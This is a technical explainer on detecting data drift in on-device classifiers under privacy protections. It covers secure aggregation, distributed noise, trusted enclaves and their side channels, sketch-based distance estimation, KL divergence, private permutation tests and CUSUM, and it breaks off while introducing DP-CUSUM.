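Secure aggregation avoids the large error by revealing only the exact sum of the reports instead of falsifying individual ones. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its report and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the bits 1, 0 and 1, and do all their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 12, and B and C share 58.

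- A sends 1 + 37 + 12 = 50.
- B sends 0 − 37 + 58 = 21.
- C sends 1 − 12 − 58 = −69, which is 31 modulo 100.

The three numbers add up to 102, or 2 modulo 100, which is the true number of corrections. Each number on its own looks random, because the masks are random.

If C loses its connection before sending, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. The phones therefore exchange backup information at the start, which the remaining phones can use to help the coordinator remove C's masks. This requires several rounds of messages, and the phones have to stay online between them, which they often fail to do.

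The method also makes phones send much more data when a report has many possible values. Without protection, a phone can name one of the million or so combinations of 20 yes-or-no features in 20 bits. Under basic secure aggregation, it has to send a masked number for every combination, because leaving out the empty ones would reveal which one it holds. With 10,000 phones, each sends about 1.8 megabytes. Chen, Özgür and colleagues (2022), in *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation*, proved that any perfectly secure method that recovers the exact histogram needs on the order of n·log d bits per phone, where n is the number of phones and d the number of bins. Ignoring constant factors, that is 25 kilobytes here. They also showed that an approximate histogram can need less, so the noise added for differential privacy reduces the data each phone must send.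 The correction rate avoids this problem because it needs only one masked number per phone.

If the coordinator secretly controls all but one of the phones, it can subtract their reports from the sum to get the remaining phone's report. Even with an honest coordinator, as Chen and colleagues note, secure aggregation alone does not provide differential privacy, because the sum contains no noise.

### Noise shared among the phones

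In the distributed model, each phone adds a small random amount to its report before masking it, and these amounts add up to the noise that a trusted coordinator would have used.

For Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, phone i can draw two numbers, gᵢ and hᵢ, from a gamma distribution with shape 1/n and scale 1/ε, and add gᵢ − hᵢ to its bit xᵢ. The coordinator then obtains

sum of xᵢ + (sum of gᵢ) − (sum of hᵢ)

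The n gamma numbers in each bracket add up to an exponentially distributed number, and the difference between two such sums has exactly the Laplace distribution. The error in the correction rate is therefore the same as with a trusted coordinator. It is 0.07 percentage points for 100,000 phones, and nearly all of it comes from sampling. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for whole histograms, where their distributed scheme comes close to the best accuracy possible with a trusted server.

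But each phone's share of the noise is far too small to protect its own report. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so a practical system uses a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution. At ε = 1 with 100,000 phones, only about one phone in 109,000 changes its number. Nearly every phone submits its exact number under its mask, so if secure aggregation fails, the noise gives individual users practically no protection. Under randomised response, the server holds no exact answers for anyone to uncover.

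The total secret noise can also fall short if some phones drop out or reveal their shares to a curious coordinator. The designers can compensate by having each phone add more noise. If they assume that only half the phones will contribute secret noise, they double the variance of each share. When every phone takes part, the total noise then has a standard deviation of 2 corrections instead of 1.4. This barely reduces accuracy, because sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 69.

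### Trusted execution environments

Cryptographic aggregation is good at sums but poor at most other calculations. A trusted execution environment can run ordinary programs, and the hardware isolates it even from the server's operating system. Phones encrypt their reports so that only the program inside can read them. That program sums the reports, adds the noise once, and releases the result, so the accuracy again matches that of a trusted coordinator. The server's operator should see only the encrypted reports and the noisy result.

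Before sending its data, the phone checks that the right program will receive it. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key built into the chip, a process called attestation. The phone compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends nothing if they differ.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, final version 2025) describes PAPAYA, Meta's system for querying phones. The system aggregates reports in enclaves, the protected areas that Intel's SGX technology provides. Each phone checks the enclave by attestation and sends one encrypted report, so it does not have to wait for other phones or take part in a second round. Srinivas and colleagues compared local, distributed and central noise at ε = 1.

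The choice still matters in a fleet of 100 million phones, because drift often affects only some users and an operator may want to look at each combination of language, region and app version. Randomised response at ε = 1 would give the overall correction rate a standard error of only 0.01 percentage points. But if these combinations divide the fleet into 10,000 groups of 10,000 phones each, the standard error within a group is about 1 percentage point with randomised response and 0.2 with noise added in the enclave.

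Google has replaced local privacy with hardware protection for finding words that people have started typing but that Gboard's dictionary lacks. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the earlier method used local privacy with ε = 10 per device per day, took weeks to run, and often found nothing in languages with few users. The new method collects the words in a trusted execution environment, adds noise to the counts, and publishes only words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week.

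The two guarantees protect against different threats. The old one, with ε = 10, was weak, and ε could add up to 70 over a week, but it held even if someone at Google inspected the individual reports. The new guarantee is much stronger, but it depends on the hardware keeping the data isolated, and anyone who defeats that isolation can read the actual words.

Gboard's system also controls how often a program may use the data. A separate program, the ledger, holds the decryption keys and releases them only for processing steps that the phone approved when it uploaded its data. The ledger blocks the same analysis from running twice on the same data, because an analyst could otherwise average the results to remove the noise. If the ledger crashed, the keys would be lost and all the data would be unrecoverable, so Google runs several synchronised copies. Google also publishes the source code and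 records the approved programs in a public log, where outsiders can check them.

### Side channels

Programs leave traces on the machine that runs them, such as the time they take and the memory they use. The isolation does not hide all of these traces, which are called side channels. *SNPeek*, which presents a toolkit for measuring the leakage on AMD's version of the hardware, places the responsibility for dealing with side channels on the developers of each application, because the hardware's security guarantees exclude them. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in Intel's newer TDX technology. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk on Google's system, Tandon (2026) qualified the promise of confidentiality with the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware".

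Differential privacy does not automatically help, because the program usually adds noise only at the end. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found this weakness in Google's platform. To handle large amounts of data, several protected machines each count a portion of it and send their partial counts to a final machine, which adds the noise. These messages are encrypted, but anyone watching the network can see their length. That length depended on which categories appeared in the data, so an insider who controlled most of the input could have learned something about the remaining user. The amount of memory in use carried similar information.

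Bell-Clark and colleagues have fixed the first problem by adding a random amount of padding to each message. The padding's relative overhead halves each time the number of categories doubles. For the second problem, they propose randomising when the program reserves more memory. They list four other channels, including message timing and memory access patterns, as open research. They describe a hypothetical insider and report no actual breach.

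A simple drift monitor can avoid some of these leaks by using a fixed list of bins and always sending a number of the same width for every bin, including the empty ones. The length of its messages then doesn't depend on the data. Gboard can't do this because no one can list the new words in advance.

### Combining cryptography with hardware

In May 2026 Google announced a system that uses both kinds of protection. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new side channels, so a system should protect the data even if its hardware protection fails. Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but they saw limited use because phones had to stay online for several rounds. In the new system each phone sends a single message.

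Gascón and Raykova do not name the protocol, but their description matches Willow, which they and three colleagues at Google had already published (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024). Waiting for a full group is a problem because, in that paper's example, ten phones check in every second, so a group of 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes to assemble, and by then some of the first may no longer be available. Willow avoids the wait by using a small committee, which can consist of ordinary devices.

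1. The committee creates a public key that anyone can use for encryption. Each member holds one piece of the matching decryption key.
2. Each phone encrypts its report with a fresh key of its own, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends both to the server in one message. It can then disconnect.
3. The server adds up the encrypted reports and, separately, the encrypted keys. It can do this without decrypting anything.
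4. The committee members jointly decrypt the sum of the keys.
5. The server uses this sum to decrypt the sum of the reports.

A simplified example shows why the last step works. Suppose each phone encrypts its report just by adding its key. Two phones with reports 1 and 0 and keys 37 and 58 send 38 and 58. The server adds these to get 96, the committee reveals that the keys add up to 95, and the difference, 1, is the number of corrections. The real encryption is more complicated, but reports and keys add up in the same way.

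For a report with 100,000 entries, each phone uploads less than 500 kilobytes and the server does about 0.4 seconds of computation on it. The committee's work does not depend on the length of the report. The experiments used a committee of 100.

The protection fails if the server conspires with a majority of the committee, since together they could decrypt individual keys and then the reports. A dishonest minority of the committee can only stop the computation, and must do so before it knows the result. A dishonest server might try to submit one phone's key for decryption instead of the sum. In the version of Willow designed for this threat, a second group of devices, the verifiers, checks how many phones the sum includes and that none appears twice. The server can still leave phones out or combine a real user's report only with fake ones, which is one reason to add differential privacy.

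In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that the total work of checking grows in proportion to the number of phones. Their revised protocol lets a verifier check a sum over 8 million phones in less than a second, about 100,000 times faster than in Willow. They also found that Willow's security proof did not fully exclude an attack in which a dishonest participant builds its own message from other people's encrypted messages. WillowFold closes this gap by requiring a stronger kind of cryptographic proof.

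Google's system aggregates the reports inside a trusted execution environment. Attestation lets phones and outsiders check that the server follows the published protocol. The program that adds up the reports handles them only in encrypted form, so a side channel would expose little about any one user. According to Gascón and Raykova, data is unencrypted outside the phone only after it has been aggregated and anonymised. An attacker who defeats the hardware therefore still has to break the cryptography or corrupt the committee to read individual reports.

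The combination works for sums, which are enough for correction counts and score histograms, and Google is still exploring which other calculations it could support. Sums are not enough for Google's Recorder system, which Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes as running a language model on the data inside the trusted environment. The model has to read the text, so the system depends on the hardware to keep the text secret.

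### Deployment and the missing drift results

The first planned use of the combined system is Android SafetyCore, a service on phones with Android 9 or later that helps apps protect users from unwanted content. Its classifiers run on the phone, so Google cannot see when they are wrong. The developers want to measure how often the classifiers catch real threats across many devices and adjust their thresholds accordingly. This is close to the case of the phone classifier. Gascón and Raykova write both that Google is already using the system with the SafetyCore team and that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. They give no number of devices, value of ε or measurements, so the announcement is not evidence of a working deployment.

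The Gboard system, by contrast, runs in production, and so did the two earlier generations of secure aggregation. Meta's test showed that hardware-protected queries work on nearly 100 million phones.

None of these publications reports a test of drift detection. Gascón and Raykova list "Is the model drifting?" among the questions that private analytics should answer, and give the example of a translation model that struggles with new slang in one region, but they don't report detecting such a case. The closest result is Gboard's list of new words, because new vocabulary is a change in the inputs. Van Overveldt and Ramage counted the words they found, but did not measure how long the system took to detect a word after it became popular, or whether the typing model had become less accurate in the meantime.

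## Comparing two periods with private summaries

Whichever protection the phones use, the coordinator gets totals that may contain noise. To detect drift, it compares the totals from a reference period with current ones. It can estimate the distance between the two distributions or test whether they differ.

### A distance worked by hand

Suppose each phone picks one message a week at random and assigns it to one of four categories.

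| Category | Reference period | Current period | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 50% | 44% | 0.06 |
| Delivery notices | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Advertising | 15% | 17% | 0.02 |
| Other | 10% | 14% | 0.04 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the last column:

½ × (0.06 + 0 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.06

A distance of 0.06 means that 6% of messages would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other, and that no category or group of categories has gained or lost more than 6 percentage points. For the correction rate, the only categories are corrected and uncorrected, so the rise from 5% to 8% is a distance of 0.03.

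The table shows the true shares among all messages, but the coordinator sees only a sample. With 1,000 phones, personal messages might make up 51% of the sample one week and 49% the next, even though the true share is the same. The absolute values make every error positive, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Two samples of 1,000 from the same reference distribution are 0.028 apart on average.

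Privacy noise increases this false distance. A histogram has a sensitivity of 2, so each count needs Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 28, or 2.8 percentage points among 1,000 phones. The average apparent distance then rises to 0.067, which is larger than the real change in the table above.

| Phones in each period | Sampling alone | With noise at ε = 1 | With noise at ε = 0.1 |
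|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

These averages apply when noise is added to each total only once, as it is with a trusted coordinator or when the noise is shared among the phones.

The coordinator can get a better estimate by averaging the histograms from several weeks before computing one distance, because the errors in the histograms cancel. Averaging the distances instead doesn't help, since each is too large. Subtracting the average false distance doesn't work either, because the excess shrinks as the true distance grows. With 1,000 phones at ε = 0.1, a true distance of 0.06 appears as about 0.09 on average, and subtracting the average false distance of 0.067 would leave only 0.023.

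Histograms with many categories make the problem much worse. The false distance from sampling grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories, but the false distance from privacy noise grows in direct proportion to that number. With k categories and n phones, privacy noise adds about 1.5k/(εn). Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so with a million phones and ε = 1, the formula gives about 1.6, although no true distance can exceed 1.

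### Sketches for long lists of categories

Text has this problem because a histogram of words needs an entry for every word anyone might use. *Federated Data Distribution Shift Estimation* (Cormode and Ting, 2025) compresses the histogram into a sketch, a short array of numbers from which the coordinator can estimate the distance without rebuilding the histogram. Let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the share of word i in the two periods, and let xᵢ = ½(Pᵢ − Qᵢ). The total variation distance is then the sum of |xᵢ| over all words.

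1. Each phone counts its words and multiplies each count by a weight. To get the weight, it applies a hash function, which turns word i into a number uᵢ between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is the same on every phone. The weight is 1/uᵢ.
2. The phone enters the weighted counts in an array called a CountSketch. In every row of the array, a second hash function assigns each word to a cell and gives it a plus or a minus sign. Several words share each cell, but because their signs are random, they tend to cancel when the coordinator looks up one of them.
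3. The coordinator adds the phones' arrays cell by cell, for example with secure aggregation, and divides by the total number of words. Every step so far consists of multiplying and adding, so the result is exactly the sketch of everyone's combined text.
4. The coordinator subtracts the sketch of the reference period cell by cell and halves the result. This gives a sketch of the weighted differences xᵢ/uᵢ. The coordinator therefore has to keep only the old sketch and not the old messages.
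5. It looks up individual words in this sketch and estimates the distance from the largest values.

The random weights make words with large changes more likely to stand out. A word's weighted difference |xᵢ|/uᵢ reaches a threshold τ exactly when uᵢ is at most |xᵢ|/τ, which happens with probability |xᵢ|/τ. For example, if the share of the word "parcel" rises from 1% to 3%, so that |xᵢ| is 0.01, the word reaches a threshold of τ = 5 with probability 0.002.

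A single set of weights would give a very rough answer, so the method imitates k = 10,000 independent sets. "Parcel" should pass in about 20 of them. Each pass counts for τ/k, or 0.0005, so the word contributes 0.01 on average, the right amount. Adding up the contributions of all words gives the heavy-hitter estimate of the distance.

The top-k estimate uses the same sketch but no fixed threshold. If the true distance is D, about kD/t of the weighted differences should exceed any level t, so about k/2 should exceed 2D. The coordinator therefore ranks the weighted differences from largest to smallest and halves the one in position k/2 to estimate D. Cormode and Ting average 100 values starting from that position to make the result more stable.

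For each word, the phone draws only the largest of the 10,000 weights, which it can do in one step, because computing all of them would be too slow. The coordinator fills in the others statistically at the end. The default sketch takes 160 kilobytes. It consists of 30,000 cells and a list of the 10,000 words with the largest weighted counts, with four bytes for each cell and each word.

The coordinator needs a list of words to look up in the array, and secure aggregation of the array doesn't provide one. Cormode and Ting suggest collecting the words through anonymous messages or a second round of secure aggregation. The phones can also replace each word with a code from a hash function kept secret from the server, since the distance doesn't depend on what the words are.

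To provide differential privacy, each phone adds noise to its word counts before it builds the sketch, and deletes every word whose noisy count is at or below a threshold. Without the deletion, the phone would have to add noise for every word in the language, including those its user never typed. But the deletion removes most words that a user typed only once or twice. In a first test with ε = 3, Cormode and Ting set the threshold at 4. A new slang term that a million people each use once a week could then be almost absent from the sketches.

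### How far to trust the sketch results

Cormode and Ting tested the method at ε = 3 on ten pairs of distributions from four public datasets. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Data | Groups compared | True distance | Error of top-k | Error of heavy-hitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Two halves of the collection | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Sent140 tweets | Positive and negative | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
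| Sent140 tweets | Two clusters of users | 0.195 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Celeb-A photographs | Men and women | 0.465 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| FEMNIST handwritten digits | Odd and even | 0.509 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The new sketch is a large improvement over an older kind, which had errors between 0.06 and 0.43 on the ten pairs. Cormode and Ting prefer the top-k estimate when the sketch is big enough, although the heavy-hitter estimate was better for the odd and even digits.

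The method needs a lot of text to be accurate. When Cormode and Ting used only 100,000 words from the tweets, the noise could overwhelm the signal. With a million words, the error was almost as large as the distance, and with ten million, nearly the whole dataset, it was about a tenth of the distance. If each phone contributes one ten-word message, 10,000 phones supply only 100,000 words, and it would take a million phones to supply ten million.

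Even a million phones might not be enough under local privacy. Cormode and Ting say accuracy improves with more text because the noise stays the same size. This is true if noise is added only once, to the combined counts, or if a fixed number of participants each supply more text. If each new phone adds its own full amount of noise, the total noise grows with the square root of the number of phones, so accuracy still improves, but more slowly.

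The privacy guarantee is also weaker than ε = 3 suggests, because that figure covers only one occurrence of one word. A ten-word message gets only ε = 30, and a user who contributes 20 such messages gets ε = 600, which is effectively no protection.

All the comparisons are between labels, such as positive and negative tweets, or between groups of people, rather than between two periods. They fairly test whether the method measures a known distance, but they do not show how often an alarm based on that distance would be false or how early it would detect a gradual change.

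The comparison between two halves of the IMDB collection is the closest to a case without drift. The true distance between the two sets of reviews is 0.038, and much of it may be the ordinary difference between two samples of text. The sketch estimates this distance with an error of only 0.001, but an operator who saw a distance of 0.038 between two months would still need to know what distance is normal before raising an alarm.

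A sketch has no advantage over a histogram when there are only a few categories. Cormode and Ting say that building low-dimensional distributions directly may be better, and a histogram of the four message categories needs only four numbers.

### KL divergence and the need for a public reference

Total variation distance gives little weight to rare categories. If a category falls from 1% of messages to 0.01%, it has almost disappeared, but it adds only 0.005 to the distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios and so reacts more strongly to such changes. For a reference distribution Π and a current distribution P it is

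D(Π‖P) = sum of Π(x) · ln(Π(x)/P(x)) over all categories x

The same rare category adds about 0.046 to this sum. In the four-category example, the total divergence is 0.0115. The divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a category in the reference disappears completely.

KL divergence is hard to compress because it depends on ratios. Guha, Indyk and McGregor proved that when both distributions are unknown, no sketch can be smaller than the full list of categories. *Federated and differentially private estimation of KL divergence* (Biswas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring one of the distributions to be public. If the server already has Π(x) for every x, it needs data from the phones on only a few categories. The public distribution could come from volunteers or from data the operator collected earlier under controlled conditions.

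1. The server draws a small number of categories at random from Π, so that it picks common ones more often. Ten are enough in the experiments.
2. A batch of phones counts how many of their records fall in each of these categories, and secure aggregation adds up the counts.
3. A trusted aggregator, which can be a program in an enclave, computes the ratio r = P(x)/Π(x) for each category and then the value λ(r − 1) − ln r.
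4. The aggregator adds noise to each value and passes it to the server, which averages the values over all categories and batches.

The average of −ln r over categories drawn from Π equals the KL divergence. The average of r is 1, so adding λ(r − 1) does not change the expected result. This term is meant to reduce random variation, but in the experiments the method worked best without it (λ = 0).

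Adding the noise before the logarithm instead of after it would bias the result. Suppose the true ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0, and noise moves the ratio to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The two values of −ln r are 0.69 and −0.41, which average 0.14 instead of 0. Noise can also make the ratio negative. A negative number has no logarithm, so the server would have to replace it with a small positive one. Biswas and colleagues tested a version in which the phones add the noise first, and it was less accurate.

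Differences between batches can also create a false divergence. Suppose two categories are equally common in both the reference and the current population. If one batch of phones has a 60–40 split and another has 40–60, each batch diverges from the reference by 0.02. The method averages these to get 0.02, although the population as a whole has not changed. This could easily happen if some batches come from phones that connect in the morning and others from phones that connect at night.

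Biswas and colleagues tested the method on more than 400,000 handwritten digits from over 3,500 people. They reduced each image to one of 65,536 patterns of light and dark and compared pairs of digits. The divergence ranged from 0.24 for 3 and 8 to 2.0 for 9 and 0. The average error was about 0.2 without privacy noise and close to that with ε between 0.5 and 1. Each phone had to send less than a kilobyte. The method can distinguish small divergences from large ones, but an error of 0.2 is far too large to detect a change like the 0.0115 in the four-category example, and the experiment compared digits rather than periods.

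The reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with the paper's noise formula. The main experiment used 20 batches, each containing 5% of the participants. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the noise in the final estimate, which is four times the reported error. Adding people to each batch would not reduce this noise, because when λ is zero the formula depends on the number of batches, not their size.

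The privacy guarantee holds only if every category appears at least twice in the data or the aggregator adds a constant to every count. With 65,536 patterns and a batch of 20,000 records, adding 1 to each count would spread 77% of the distribution's weight evenly over all patterns. A smaller constant distorts the data less but requires more noise. KL divergence therefore suits a moderate number of categories that all remain reasonably common, which gives up some of its advantage for rare ones.

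### A private permutation test

An operator may only need to know whether the data has changed. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that even a yes-or-no answer can disclose information, since changing one person's record can change the answer. Kim and Schrab (2026), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, protect the answer with differential privacy while strictly controlling false alarms.

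Their main test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the similarity between pairs of records instead of from random features. A kernel function k(x, y) measures the similarity, for example from 1 for identical records to near 0 for very different ones. With n records in the reference period and m in the current one,

MMD² = (average k within the reference period) + (average k within the current period) − 2 × (average k between the periods)

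If nothing has changed, records from different periods are about as similar as records from the same period, and the result is close to zero. Drift makes records from different periods less similar, which increases the result.

If the similarity is 1 for two messages in the same category and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the categories' shares in the two periods. For the four categories, MMD² is 0.0056 and MMD is 0.075.

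If the similarity lies between 0 and K, replacing one record can change MMD by at most

Δ = √(2K) / (the smaller of n and m)

With 1,000 records in each period and K = 1, Δ is 0.0014.

#### Shuffling the periods

The test decides whether an MMD is unusually large by comparing it with values from shuffled data.

1. Compute MMD for the two real periods.
2. Pool all the records, assign them to two groups of the original sizes at random, and compute MMD again. Repeat this B times.
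3. Add separate Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to the real value and to each shuffled value.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.
5. Raise the alarm if the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, such as 5%.

If nothing has changed, the real grouping is equivalent to another random grouping, so its MMD is equally likely to have any rank in the list. With B = 2,000 and α = 5%, the test raises an alarm if the real value is among the 100 largest of 2,001, which happens with probability 4.998% when there is no drift. This false-alarm rate is exact for any number of records. Setting the noise to the wrong level doesn't change it, because all the values receive the same kind of noise, but that mistake would damage the privacy guarantee or the test's ability to detect drift.

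The shuffling also removes the problem of false distance. Like the total variation distance, MMD is positive on average even without drift, but the shuffled values are too large by the same amount, so the coordinator doesn't need to know that amount.

The records have to be interchangeable. Messages from the same user tend to resemble one another, so shuffling them individually would make the ordinary variation between groups look too small. Taking one message from each user avoids this.

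#### Why the noise stays small

The decision to raise the alarm depends only on the real MMD and the cutoff it has to exceed, which is a percentile of the whole list of 2,001 values. Replacing one record changes every value in the list by at most Δ, so it changes the cutoff by at most Δ too. Kim and Schrab therefore split the privacy budget between the real MMD and the cutoff, which gives noise of scale 2Δ/ε, however many shuffles there are. Giving each of the 2,001 values an equal share of the budget would make the noise 2,001 times larger than for a single value. The guarantee covers only the decision to raise the alarm, so the coordinator should not publish the 2,001 values.

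In the example with 1,000 messages per period, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.004, which is small compared with the MMD of 0.075. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.04, more than half the distance the test is supposed to detect.

The smallest MMD that the test can reliably detect is, apart from constant factors, the larger of

1/√n and 1/(nε)

The first term comes from sampling and the second from privacy. They are equal when ε = 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 records and 0.01 for 10,000. Above that value of ε, sampling is the main limit and privacy has little effect. Kim and Schrab also proved that no other private test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when the two samples are of similar size.

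The unbiased estimator of MMD², which statisticians often prefer, works worse under strong privacy. Replacing one record can change it by at least 4/n, or 0.004 in the example, while the quantity it estimates is only 0.0056. The ordinary estimator of MMD has a sensitivity of 0.0014 and estimates 0.075, so at the same ε its signal is much larger relative to the privacy noise.

#### Tests of the test

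Kim and Schrab tried the method on artificial data and on photographs of celebrities. In the photograph experiments, one sample contained only women and the other a varying share of men. Each sample had 500 pictures in most of these experiments. They used the full images, each made up of 116,412 numbers, and a standard kernel that compares pixels in the same position. Their test detected the difference more often than every other private test they tried. On the artificial data, it was the only one to detect the change at the stricter privacy levels.

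An increase in the share of men resembles label shift, so the photograph experiment is closer to real drift than a comparison of odd and even digits. But each run compared two fixed samples of photographs that have no order in time.

One competing method shows the danger of relying on an approximate cutoff. *A Differentially Private Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Raj, Law and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test that summarises each record by its similarity to a few agreed reference points. Two data owners who don't trust each other can each publish a noisy average and covariance of these similarities, and anyone can compare them. Raj and colleagues warned that the usual large-sample formula for the cutoff can produce far too many false alarms once the summaries contain noise, and proposed a correction. When Kim and Schrab ran a version of this test on 100-dimensional data, it still raised a false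 alarm about 50% of the time instead of 5%.

The permutation test avoids that failure but is harder to run on phones. It requires a trusted party that holds individual records from both periods, and the work grows with the square of the number of records. Two samples of 10,000 messages contain about 200 million pairs. A trusted execution environment could run the test, but ordinary secure aggregation could not, because it reveals only sums. The exception is a short histogram where similarity depends only on the category. An aggregator can then shuffle the pooled counts using only each period's exact category totals, without knowing which phone sent which report.

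Other proposals keep the records in place. Chen and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Distributed Two-Sample Testing*, describe a permutation test for distributed data. In *Shift Happens* (2025), each party compares its own successive periods, using MMD for covariate shift and a measure related to KL divergence for label shift. It sends the results to an aggregator, along with its input and label distributions. The paper calls this privacy-preserving because the raw data stays with each party. However, a manufacturer's label distribution can reveal a change in its defect rate, which the manufacturers in Brunner and Montuoro's scenario wanted to hide.

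*Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) studies the same problem under local privacy, specifically how far apart two distributions must be for a test to detect the difference with given error rates.

### Measuring how far the data has moved

Total variation distance treats all categories as equally different. If every message becomes one character longer, a histogram with a bin for each length may change a lot, even though this would barely affect the classifier. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the change. It is the smallest average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is one character.

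This distance takes a lot of computation when the data has many features. The sliced version projects the data onto random lines and averages the distances along them. On each line, the distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which give the share of records below each point. Vauthier, Mérigot and Korba (2026), in *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions*, use this fact to compute the sliced distance from sums. The server sends participants random lines with a random cutoff on each. Each participant replies with the share of its records below each cutoff, and the server combines the replies. This takes only one exchange, and no participant has to sort or reveal its records.

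The method becomes differentially private if the participants add noise. This could greatly reduce accuracy, but Vauthier and colleagues did not study by how much. In their experiments with distributed data, they used 10,000 lines to group participants with similar data, not to detect drift. If 10,000 phones each answered for one message, replacing one phone's message could change all 10,000 totals by one. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would then have a scale of 10,000 on every total, as large as the number of phones. Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶ would have a much smaller standard deviation of about 530, but that is still about five percentage points. A private version would have to use far fewer lines, and the noise would still make the average of absolute differences too large when nothing has changed.

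### When to estimate a distance and when to test

A test is usually the better choice when data is scarce. Suppose a group of hospitals has 300 confirmed diagnoses in each period, split in the same four proportions as the messages. Two such samples are on average about 0.05 apart even without drift or privacy noise, so the hospitals can conclude very little from an estimated distance of 0.05. A permutation test accounts for this variation and keeps the false-alarm rate at the level they choose.

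With millions of participants, a test becomes too sensitive. Real traffic always changes slightly from week to week, so the hypothesis that nothing has changed is almost certainly false. Among ten million phones, the average false distance for the four categories is only about 0.0003, and a test would flag changes much too small to affect the classifier. Measuring the distance instead lets the operator ignore changes below a chosen tolerance and compare the size of the change between regions or app versions.

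To set that tolerance, the operator can measure the distance between several pairs of past weeks in which the classifier worked well. The comparison is fair only if those weeks had about the same number of phones, the same categories and the same ε, because each of these affects the false distance. Each extra measurement uses some of the users' privacy budget unless the operator reuses noisy histograms it has already released. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't need this history, but run weekly, it will raise two or three false alarms a year.

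## Watching a stream for the moment of change

A weekly test doesn't carry over evidence from earlier weeks, so two mildly unusual weeks in a row may each fall short of the alarm level, although together they would be strong evidence of a change. A sequential detector updates a running score with every new observation and raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both. If the earlier test on 380 phone outputs were repeated on successive batches, its average run length would be about 20 batches, or 7,600 outputs. The examples below set the average run length to one million outputs, which is about two years if 10,000 phones each report on one output a week.

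### The CUSUM score

The standard sequential detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires two distributions chosen in advance: f₀ for normal operation and f₁ for the time after the change. Each new observation x contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

which is positive if x is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. The score after observation t is

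Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁) + ℓ(Xₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches the threshold b. Replacing a negative score with zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later change would first have to make good.

For the phone classifier, f₀ has a correction rate of 5% and f₁ a rate of 8%. A corrected output adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.470, to the score, and an uncorrected one adds ln(0.92/0.95), or −0.032. Starting from zero, the score rises to 0.470 after a correction, falls to 0.149 after ten uncorrected outputs, and rises to 0.619 after another correction. While the true rate is 5%, the score falls by 0.007 per output on average and keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 8%, it rises by an average of 0.0081 per output. This average rise, I, is the KL divergence of the post-change distribution from the pre-change one.

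A threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, and the delay is then about

ln γ / I

For large γ, the formula gives the leading term of the worst-case delay, which occurs when the change arrives while the score is at its lowest. No other detector with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. For γ = one million, ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about 1,710 outputs. Because of the logarithm, doubling the run length adds only about 86 outputs to the delay.

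The choice of f₁ determines how large a change must be for the score to rise on average. With these two distributions, the true correction rate must exceed about 6.4%. If the rate rose to 6%, the score would still tend to fall, and any alarm would be due to chance. If the rate rose to 12%, the score would reach the threshold in about 490 outputs. An operator who doesn't know how large the change will be should therefore assume the smallest one that would justify an alarm. Cummings and colleagues recommended this in 2018 when they published the first private change-point methods. In their simulations, the method that locates a change in a stored record still worked well when the true change was larger than the assumed one.

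### Hiding one observation in the alarm

The time of an alarm can reveal a user's data. Someone who knows every other output can calculate that the score would have crossed the threshold at that moment only if the remaining user had made a correction. DP-CUSUM, which Xie and Zhang (2025) present in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, prevents this by adding noise in two places.

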